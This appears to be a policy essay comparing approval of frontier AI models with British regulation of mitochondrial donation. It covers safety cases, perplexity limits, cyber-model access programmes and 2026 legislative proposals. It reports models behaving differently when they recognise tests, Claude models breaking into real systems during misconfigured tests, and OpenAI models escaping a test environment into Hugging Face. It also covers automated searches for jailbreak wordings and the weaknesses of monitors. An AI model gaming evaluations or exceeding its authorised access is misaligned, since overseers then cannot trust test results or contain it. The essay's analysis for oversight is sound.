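| Models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from unnoticed, context-dependent misalignment | Low |
| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
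| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from unnoticed, pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |

Laying out the argument like this shows a reviewer which claims to test. Anthropic is least confident in the last claim, so in the worst case much depends on the first and third. For the third, it offers four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to train misaligned models, the training methods, and direct tests of alignment.

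Several kinds of evidence are better than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose alignment tests and monitoring would each miss a misaligned model 20% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time. But if any model clever enough to fool the tests can also fool the monitors, both will miss it 20% of the time. A panel reviewing a safety case should spend much of its effort looking for such shared weaknesses.

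In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders can verify these arguments yet. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could clearly disprove. Anthropic's eight numbered claims partly address the second complaint, but "somewhat likely" is not a number, and another company could divide up the same problem quite differently. The British panel left "sufficiently safe" just as vague, but it had a few quantities, such as carryover, that every laboratory measured in much the same way.

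### Perplexity as a common limit

In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could use to compare models and inform shared safety standards (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each word or fragment of a word (a token), the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Testers record the probability it gave to the token that actually came, take the negative logarithm and average the result over a long text. This average is the loss:

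loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to each actual token)

Here N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing between. Lower is better. OpenAI takes the measurement on its own code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. With natural logarithms, those are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

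On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

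Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his own company's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit:

- It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results.
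- Developers can shift the number by changing how they organise training or format the test.
- A cap on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

His strongest evidence is a set of models whose loss and ability do not match. The ability scores come from Anthropic's internal index and appear side by side in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report.

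| Model | Loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four models but ranks third in ability. The ability index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

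Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used open-weight reasoning models to estimate the size of the loophole. Among models with equal perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for closed models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't cover.

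Developers measure perplexity before the stage of training that now adds much of a model's ability, so the score may not predict what the finished model can do. Measurements of carryover, the mother's mitochondrial DNA that remains after mitochondrial donation, had a similar weakness. Low levels in Newcastle's spare embryos did not predict the higher levels in two of the babies.

A regulator could still use a fall in perplexity to trigger a fuller review, without treating a high figure as proof of safety. Developers can measure perplexity before a model is finished, and it keeps falling smoothly where task-based tests reach their limits. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz also thought it a better guide than computing power, because training keeps getting more efficient. However, each company now tests on its own private code, so only the trends are comparable. To compare the figures themselves,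 an independent body would have to hold a common secret text and run the test itself.

Kaplan wants to use several measures together, including a model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. This is a better basis for a limit, but harder to agree on. He also proposes having outside evaluators work inside the companies, an idea OpenAI's two essays left out.

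### What a clean test record can show

AI developers can run far more trials than a fertility clinic, so the arithmetic that left so much doubt after eight healthy births looks much kinder to them. After a large number *n* of independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is:

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Ten thousand trials without a failure therefore imply a failure rate below about 0.03%. That rate may still be too high for a popular product, since 100 million similar requests could produce up to 30,000 failures. A bigger problem is that the formula holds only if real use resembles the trials.

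Attackers can search for requests that get past a model's safeguards. Suppose one wording in 100,000 works. A tester who tries 10,000 wordings at random has about a 90% chance of finding none that work. An attacker who uses a program to try 500,000 has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one, and can then reuse or sell it. Mitochondrial DNA may behave unpredictably, but any resulting failure would not come from a deliberate search for weaknesses in a clinic's procedure.

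The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to distinguish tests from ordinary use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison scored 0.92.

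Recognising a test is harmless in itself, but test results are misleading if the model behaves well only when it recognises one. In the worst case, the model recognised 99% of the 10,000 clean trials described earlier and behaved well in them for that reason. Only 100 trials would then count as evidence, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.03% to 3%. If testers could not tell which 100 trials the model had failed to recognise, they could not simply repeat them.

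METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's assessment of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment tests. Anthropic lists the same problem among the limitations of its August 2026 report and concedes that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet.

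Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four cases. Anthropic then discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included the fourth case. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The incidents were so rare that a developer that searched only a few thousand transcripts would probably have reported none.

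### Does approval regulation fit AI?

Such problems lead some scholars to ask whether approval is the right model at all. The Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter took up the question in January 2024. He and Carson Ezell developed it in *An FDA for AI?*, which defines approval regulation as a minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends on them, and concludes that simply copying the American system for medicines would suit frontier AI badly. The mismatches Carpenter (2024) lists include an undefined product, deep uncertainty about harm and risks that can spread.

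The British regulations named two techniques, MST and PNT, so it is clear whether an embryologist is following one of them. An AI model is harder to define because it can change after approval, when its developer retrains it, gives it new tools or alters its safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, were versions of one model with different safeguards and dangers. A licence would have to cover the model, its tools, its safeguards and who may use it, and specify which changes require a new application.

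Economists call uncertainty "Knightian" when nobody can put sensible probabilities on the outcomes. A drug trial compares known harms in two groups of patients, whereas experts on AI disagree about which disasters are possible. The British panel faced a mild form of this uncertainty over reversion, which it could neither explain nor predict. But it knew the worst possible outcome, a child with mitochondrial disease, and roughly how many children were at risk.

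**AI risks can spread beyond a test.** If a new drug harms the volunteers in a trial, doctors stop the trial and the harm mostly ends there. But a stolen model can be copied without limit, and a working attack technique can reach thousands of criminals. Even an experiment can harm outsiders, as the four misconfigured tests showed. This is the most serious of the three objections, because approval regulation depends on gathering evidence safely before permission is granted.

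Supporters of approval have replied by proposing to grant permission in stages. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) would first require developers to notify the government of large training runs, and later to submit a safety case and perhaps get approval before training. Stronger security and checks on data centres would follow. Finally, regulators would use independent tests to decide whether to allow a model's release, and could ask for more tests or better safeguards instead of refusing.

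Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe separate gates for training a model, offering online access to it and releasing its parameters. They borrow from American regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power. A nuclear operator, for example, needs one permit to build a reactor and another to run it.

Staged review helps with the difficulty of defining AI as a product, since each permission covers a particular act. It helps somewhat with risks that spread, because a regulator can demand the strongest evidence before the release of a model's parameters, which is the one step nobody can reverse. It does little about deep uncertainty, because a developer asking to train a model has to predict abilities that it will only discover after training.

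AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) answers that objection more directly. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how medicines worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, poor evidence is a reason to require approval, because companies will produce evidence if they cannot sell their products without it. The history of mitochondrial donation partly supports this. Researchers at Newcastle and Oregon carried out experiments from the panel's list while the treatment was still banned, although, as university researchers, they also had scientific reasons to do so.

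The proposals acknowledge weaknesses. Mark and Scher warn that American administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Belfield's scheme covers models trained with more than about 10²⁶ operations and assumes that progress will keep depending on computing power. Kaplan has since disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below that threshold. A regulator using it, as California does, could now miss some of the most capable models.

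Carpenter and Ezell have shown why the FDA's procedure will not transfer unchanged, but not that requiring permission is unworkable. They expect better testing methods to remove some of the difficulties. Someone has to identify the missing methods, as the British panel did in 2011.

### A first list of critical experiments for cyberattack

The ability to carry out cyberattacks is a good one to start with, because testers can build copies of real networks and see whether an attack succeeds. They cannot safely do the equivalent with a biological weapon. The US government already has a benchmark for cyberattack ability, but it is classified. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained after the withdrawals of summer 2026 that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". A published list would tell developers and the public what is required for release.

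No panel has drawn one up. A first version might contain five experiments, each with a result that would hold back general release:

| Experiment | What it would test | Result that would hold back release |
|---|---|---|
| Containment check | Whether anything can get out of the test network | Any route to the internet |
| Complete attacks | Whether the model, without safeguards, can break into copies of well-defended networks and disable them | Success, unless the next two experiments show that the public version prevents it |
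| Novice trial | Whether the public version helps beginners more than existing tools do | An improvement above a limit fixed beforehand |
| Attack on the safeguards | Whether skilled outsiders can unlock the blocked abilities in a set number of hours | Any method that unlocks them broadly |
| Disguised tests | Whether the model behaves differently when a task looks like real work | A clear difference, which would make the other results unreliable |

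The containment check has to come first because of what happened in Anthropic's misconfigured tests. One outside partner had built all four of those tests, so someone other than the company that built the test network should do the check.

Tests should use complete attacks because partial success, such as GPT-5.6's with browser flaws, is hard to interpret. The test set should also include some networks that the model fails to break into. Otherwise, testers will learn only that the model's ability exceeds the level of the hardest task, which is all METR learned about Mythos 5.

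The novice trial would measure marginal risk directly, but it would need more people than one might expect. Suppose 10 of 100 volunteers succeed with existing tools, and 25 of another 100 succeed with the new model. The improvement is 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 25. If the panel had set its limit at 10 points, the trial would not show whether the model exceeded it. With 400 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 10 to 20.

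The disguised tests would check the other four. Testers would give the model matching tasks, some that look like an examination and some that look like a customer's ordinary work, and compare its behavior. The model may recognize the disguised tasks as tests, so the panel should also ask how often it mentions being tested and treat frequent mentions as a reason to doubt the results.

The panel should publish its limits before it sees any results. This would prevent the complaint David Clancy made about the British panel, that its standard was undefined. The panel could keep the exact tasks secret.

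An AI review panel would also have to work further ahead than the British panel on mitochondrial donation did. Researchers had five years between the British panel's first list of experiments and its last review, whereas officials cleared GPT-5.6 for general release in twelve days. Recruiting 800 volunteers or building a realistic copy of a power company's network takes longer than that, so the AI panel would need to commission both before the model to be tested exists.

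## Case-by-case permission and monitoring for AI

The HFEA approved 35 women for mitochondrial donation between August 2017 and July 2025, fewer than five a year. More than a billion people use AI. Checking each of them for one minute would occupy about 10,000 officials for a year. An AI regulator therefore cannot approve every user individually, and has to decide what else could count as a "case".

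### Five possible units

A regulator could approve a company, a model version, a capability, a class of use or a customer. The numbers of decisions in this table are rough estimates.

| Unit | What the regulator would examine | Decisions a year | How someone could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Security, testing methods, past incidents | About 8 | Move the work to an unlicensed affiliate |
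| Model version | Abilities and safeguards of one release | About 15, or nearly 800 if every update counts | Describe a major change as a minor update |
| Capability | Tests for one danger, such as cyberattack | Up to 45 for three capabilities | Split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces |
| Class of use | Benefits and dangers of, say, biomedical research | Perhaps 20 | Give a false purpose |
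| Customer | Identity, security and intended work | Thousands | Steal or share an approved account |

The Center for American Progress names eight developers of frontier models: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the lead, followed by Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Licensing each company yearly would require eight decisions a year, fewer than the ten patient approvals the HFEA gave in 2018.

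*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 14 to 16 new models a year that use at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run so far, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. A fixed threshold would catch far more over time. The paper forecasts that the number of models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations will grow from about 30 in April 2025 to about 165 by the end of 2028. Both counts are based on computing power, so they miss models that reach the frontier with less of it.

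A regulator could manage fifteen decisions a year, but models also change between releases. Ball (2025) wrote in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers were updating their models' parameters almost weekly. If 15 models each needed approval for a weekly update, the regulator would make 780 decisions a year. It would have to exempt small changes, which would give developers a reason to describe larger changes as small.

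The speed of review is a problem even leaving updates aside. OpenAI introduced four specialised cybersecurity models between 14 April and 5 November 2026, about one every ten weeks. The HFEA typically took 15 weeks to decide each patient's case. At that pace, GPT‑5.4‑Cyber would have received approval in late July, but OpenAI had its successor ready by 7 May.

Developers already base some decisions on what a model can do. In August OpenAI delayed a model called Astra after it reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A licence based on capability would exempt harmless models, but it could not easily separate defensive from offensive uses, since both depend on finding security flaws.

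The HFEA approves embryo testing by class of use. Once its committee has accepted a condition, licensed clinics can test for it without seeking permission for each patient, which lets the regulator manage a list of more than 2,000 conditions. It reserves individual approval for mitochondrial donation, which is newer and less certain. An AI regulator could likewise approve customers one by one while a capability is new, then move to approving whole classes of use as evidence accumulates.

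### Restricted access to cyber models

The closest equivalent to approving individual patients is approving individual customers, which Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2026 for the models best at finding and exploiting software flaws.

In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It withheld the model from the public because hackers might exploit it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains how it chose about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries in June. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements and maintain software where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

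By November, organisations could apply for access to a later version. TrustList's software directory entry, *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes separate application routes for security work and life sciences, plus access for business customers through Anthropic's security product. A company that wanted the model for general programming had no way to get access. Anthropic thus combined two of the units by approving a class of use and then each customer within it.

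OpenAI's programme is larger. It began in February and had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). At the HFEA's pace, that many approvals would take more than 400 years. OpenAI reached that number partly by automating identity checks. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted clear, objective criteria and did not think it practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

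OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue gives customers a general model without the outer filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them models specially trained for security research. Customers in both tiers must prove their identity, accept monitoring, keep to approved uses and sign legal statements. Since September, individual users have also needed a physical security key, which makes their accounts harder to steal.

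The Red tier allows far more than the Blue tier. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out requests involving advanced attack techniques. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, available only in the Red tier, completed 95% of the requests. The general model completed 2% in the Blue tier and 1.5% with its normal safeguards.

OpenAI recommends Blue for most customers. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the specialised models are relevant only when a customer's authorised work still runs into refusals. The HFEA similarly reserves mitochondrial donation for women whom embryo testing is unlikely to help. In both cases, the applicant should first try the familiar option or show why it would not work.

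The main difference is who decides. The Newcastle clinic cannot approve its own patients, but Anthropic and OpenAI approve customers who will pay them. The companies have announced how many customers they admitted but not how many they refused, so outsiders can't tell how strict the checks are.

### Government choice of customers

The US government has also influenced which organisations get access. In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add some 70 organisations to Glasswing, for a total of about 120, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). It reportedly objected that computing power was short. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Five weeks later, after more discussions with officials, the company announced that it was expanding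 Glasswing to about 150 new organisations.

Officials became more directly involved after they forced the withdrawal of Mythos 5 in June, and at first they restored it only to organisations named in an annex to a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes the letter, which also covered those organisations' foreign employees. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, but the administration did not say how it had vetted them, DW reported. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

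On the same day, OpenAI began previewing GPT‑5.6 with a group of government-approved companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) puts their number at around 20. Sam Altman accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". His objection was reasonable while officials published no criteria.

The British policy writer oliritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that a regulator answerable to Parliament should have chosen Glasswing's members. Anthropic's executives chose them instead, after talking to businesses such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Apple. The British government had no formal say, although some of the software at risk runs British services.

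The HFEA offers a better arrangement than either, because a statutory committee, rather than the clinic or a minister, uses published questions to decide which patients can be treated. A similar committee could have reviewed Glasswing's first 50 partners, but it could not closely examine 2,000 customers, let alone the hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals that Anthropic expects to need such tools.

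At that scale, the regulator could write the criteria, let companies apply them, and inspect a random sample of the files. If 5% of a company's approvals broke the rules, a sample of 100 files would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one bad approval.

### Licensing the company or the model

Ball thinks the company that builds AI models is the right thing to regulate, because it changes more slowly than its models do. A threshold that covers only the best models today will soon cover ordinary ones, made by small firms that cannot afford to comply. Thresholds based on early training also missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability later. Future models may learn continuously, so a regulator might never have a finished version to examine.

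Regulating the company would also cover its security and research practices and the models it uses only internally. Caputo (2025) gives some support to this view in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointing out that the EU's AI Act applies to "models", while the danger may increasingly come from systems and agents, in which developers combine a model with tools and let it act.

Ball's own scheme is voluntary. Governments would authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. This protection gives developers a reason to join, but the scheme is not approval regulation, because uncertified developers could still release their models.

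Supporters of model-level rules answer that some protections have to be built into the product. Oliritchie compares AI with cars, where governments regulate both how people drive and whether the car has seatbelts. If society wants models that resist jailbreaks, it makes more sense for a regulator to ask a few developers to build in that resistance once than to ask thousands of businesses that cannot build it.

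He is arguing against the view that governments should regulate only how people use AI, so much of this is compatible with Ball's view, which also puts the duties on developers. A stronger reply to Ball is that a careful company can still make a dangerous product. OpenAI trained both the model that completed 2% of the advanced attack requests and the one that completed 95%. Inspectors could find OpenAI's procedures excellent without learning which of those models the public should have.

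British law requires both a licence for the clinic and approval for each patient. An AI regulator could similarly license the company and let it make routine updates under that licence. The company would need separate permission for a new frontier model, an update that greatly increases a dangerous ability, or a version with fewer safeguards. The regulator would make a few dozen of these decisions a year, based on the estimates above. This approach would address Ball's point about weekly updates without leaving the most important releases to the company's judgment.

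### Watching a model after release

After releasing a model that runs on its own computers, an AI provider can see how customers use it, change the safeguards overnight and switch the model off, none of which a clinic can do after a birth.

A patient's approval for mitochondrial donation covers one treatment with one purpose, but customers keep finding new uses for an AI model and connecting it to new tools, so the evidence behind the model's approval goes out of date. Permission for a model therefore has to depend on continued monitoring, whereas Newcastle's patients could decline follow-up and still have the treatment.

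Providers can see all their customers' requests, but monitoring them is hard because false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose 2,000 approved organisations each send 10,000 requests a day, and one request in a million is part of an attack. A monitor that catches 90% of the attack requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise 18 correct alarms a day and about 20,000 false ones. Vetting makes the alarms easier to sort. If the provider knows which systems a customer is allowed to test, it can dismiss many alarms quickly and concentrate on requests aimed at someone else's network.

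Some customers do not want to be monitored. OpenAI may restrict its most permissive models for customers whose data it doesn't keep, or who use them through another company's platform, because it cannot see how they use the models. In late October it told members of Daybreak Blue that it would use data from personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing. Security researchers feared this would mean training a competitor. OpenAI then said that members could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). A licence could settle this in advance by making safety monitoring compulsory and banning any other use of the records.

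A trustworthy customer's model can still act outside its permitted limits. In the summer, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and code. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI trained GPT‑6 Cyber on a simulation of the incident to teach it to stay out of systems it isn't authorised to access. The new model also has to check in with OpenAI more often when someone requests a high-risk action.

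Background checks on customers would not have prevented that incident, so a regulator would also need rules about where the model runs. OpenAI already advises Daybreak customers to isolate security work from the open internet and sensitive systems, test that isolation regularly and specify which systems the model may access. The regulator could make these steps conditions of access to the most permissive models.

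### Incident reports and withdrawal

Developers already have to report serious incidents in Europe and California, but they don't hold a licence there that a report could affect. Under a licence, a serious incident could automatically stop the developer from adding customers until the regulator had reviewed the incident. Existing customers could keep using the system unless the regulator found an immediate danger.

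Such a rule would give companies a reason not to search thoroughly for incidents. Anthropic found one of its four cybersecurity incidents only in a second, wider search, and a company facing a sales freeze might be less thorough. The penalty for hiding an incident would have to cost the company more than the freeze, and inspectors would need access to the logs.

In Britain, companies voluntarily give the government's AI Security Institute early access to their models. Oliritchie discusses the risk that companies would become less open if a regulator could use the institute's findings against them. He proposes keeping the two bodies separate and strictly limiting what they share. That would protect voluntary research, but the regulator would still need its own power to demand reports. Otherwise, it would learn about problems only when companies chose to disclose them.

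Switching a model off also has limits. It does not delete attack code that the model has already written, and it takes the tool away from defenders as well as attackers. The June order concerned only foreign users, but Anthropic had to cut off everyone. Good customer records would let a regulator suspend only one account or one class of use. Neither kind of suspension works for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

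### Starting small, and when to widen

The HFEA began with the women who had the most to gain from mitochondrial donation and the fewest alternatives. Anthropic applied the first of these criteria, potential benefit, when it favoured organisations whose software could harm the most people if attacked.

Glasswing's small group of partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. Anthropic also used the model to search open-source software for flaws. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated high or critical. According to Anthropic, they confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws and that 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating.

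Early use also showed that partners could find flaws faster than engineers could check and repair them. A general release would have made this problem worse. Admitting more organisations that only look for flaws would have lengthened the repair queue, so it made sense for Anthropic to bring in more vendors that maintain widely used software and can fix it.

These results are mainly evidence of benefit. A decision to widen access also needs evidence about misuse, and a small group provides little of it. If none of 50 customers misuses a model, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. If none of 200 does, the limit falls to 1.5%, but that still means as many as 30 of the next 2,000 customers could misuse it. Even these estimates are optimistic, because a company tends to admit the most trustworthy applicants first.

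Before each expansion, the regulator should test the controls directly against requirements set in advance. It could send disguised attack requests through some approved accounts and measure how many the provider catches. It could also check whether customers keep the model inside the agreed systems and whether flaws are being repaired as fast as they are discovered.

Permissions should also expire, because AI changes much faster than fertility treatment. With a six-month licence, the developer would have to show at each renewal that its safeguards still worked against the latest jailbreaks.

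Restrictions need an end date because a model's marginal risk can change as other companies release similar models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. The regulator should therefore reassess the model's marginal risk at each renewal and tighten or relax the rules.

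A fixed expiry date could do harm if officials were slow to decide on a renewal and a hospital or power company suddenly lost its defensive tools. To prevent this, the licence could let existing customers keep their access while a renewal is pending, but bar the developer from adding new ones.

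## What a legislature would authorise

A regulator can refuse to approve a frontier model only if the law lets it. British law gave the HFEA this power over mitochondrial donation in four steps. Parliament banned the treatment, gave ministers a power to lift the ban for particular techniques, voted on the two techniques they proposed, and left the HFEA to decide when patients could have them. A legislature could follow the same steps for AI, but it would have to decide what the law should name and how to ban something that people already use.

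### The cost of naming techniques

The 2015 regulations named only MST and PNT, so no clinic may offer polar body transfer, a method with lower carryover that the expert panel had found promising. In *The regulation of scientific developments*, a June 2022 paper for its advisers on law reform, the HFEA complained that the method would stay unlawful "even if clinically more effective". It called the Act that governs it "overly prescriptive" and suggested that Parliament set the principles and let the regulator decide which techniques satisfy them.

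The Act is more flexible than that complaint implies. The two techniques are listed in the regulations, not in the Act itself, so ministers could add a third with another vote in each House. Seven years after the first vote, they had not added one.

Naming the techniques also helped to win the vote in 2015, because ministers could promise that any other technique would have to come before Parliament. That promise would have meant little if the HFEA had been free to extend the list.

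The HFEA's paper describes another weakness, which matters more for AI, in that the law offers almost nothing between "authorised" and "not authorised". When the HFEA approves a new process for fertility clinics, its policy is to review the results after two years, but it has no explicit power to specify what evidence clinics must submit. Clinics can keep using the process while the HFEA extends the review and stays "relatively unsighted on the outcomes". The HFEA also cannot restrict a process to research studies. An AI law should include intermediate permissions from the start, such as release to a limited set of customers with compulsory reporting.

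Amending the law has proved slow. The HFEA began to discuss reform publicly in 2020 and published its recommendations in *Modernising fertility law* (2023). The HFEA wanted a power to fine clinics, more discretion over new treatments and an Act that was "future-proof". In a Lords debate in June 2026 (Hansard, 2026), Baroness Deech, a former head of the HFEA, was still asking for a select committee to examine the proposals. She acknowledged that governments had a reason to hesitate, because legislators might "pile in with restrictions" once they reopened the subject.

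### The cost of naming a number

AI laws usually specify an amount of computation rather than a technique. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but below California's of 10²⁶.

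The number is useful because a developer can calculate it before training starts and an inspector can check it against the hardware used. Nobody has to agree first on how dangerous the model will be.

The figure of 10²⁶ comes from an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, which used it as a threshold for reporting to the government. California's definition, reproduced in the legal database CounselStack, uses the same number, as does *The FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives. Both texts also keep the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

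Developers, meanwhile, have learned to reach the same level of ability with less computation. If the amount they need falls by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 could be matched in 2026 with about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold. Jared Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10²⁶ suggests that something like this is already happening.

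Legislators have tried to keep up by changing what counts towards the compute threshold. California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the FRONTIER Act includes any "subsequent substantial modification", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors. This catches models that gain much of their ability after the first stage of training, but not models that become equally capable with less compute. The EU's AI Act handles this better, because the European Commission can change the threshold and designate a dangerous model that falls below it.

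An out-of-date definition has opposite effects in the two fields. British law bans whatever the regulations leave out, so a promising technique stays illegal and patients go without it. AI laws apply only to what they include, so a dangerous model can escape them and put the public at risk. An AI law could reduce that risk by covering any model that exceeds either a computing threshold or a set score on official tests of dangerous abilities. Agreeing on the wording would still be hard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that American states and foreign governments disagree on key definitions and scope, and that such details have often held up legislation.

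### The proposals of 2026

The strongest current proposal comes from the head of a company it would regulate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for American legislation. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

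1. A developer would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine every frontier model. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
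4. A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help to build its successor.
5. The law would moderate how fast abilities advance across the whole industry.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before each generation of models helps with the next. Anthropic already waits 14 days. A 90-day wait would limit a company to four generations a year, however fast its models work. A 60-day wait would allow up to six, and Anthropic's present wait allows up to 26. The rule would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by making smaller improvements unless the law defined that phrase.

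In October, Politico had published a much weaker draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Under that draft, as described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The expected harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage, or 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators would have to warn the department of an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the company they were checking could pay them.

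Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that these evaluators could certify themselves. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects them to compete by offering the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer and users, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, a campaign group, points out that the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

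The draft's main fault is where it places the burden of proof. Testers of frontier models often can't say whether a danger exists, and their doubt would favour release under this bill, whereas doubt kept mitochondrial donation out of clinics under British law. In June Amodei had proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to certify an airliner before it carries passengers. His November principles are closer to that idea than Anthropic's draft was. The company has said it will rewrite the draft's wording on state laws.

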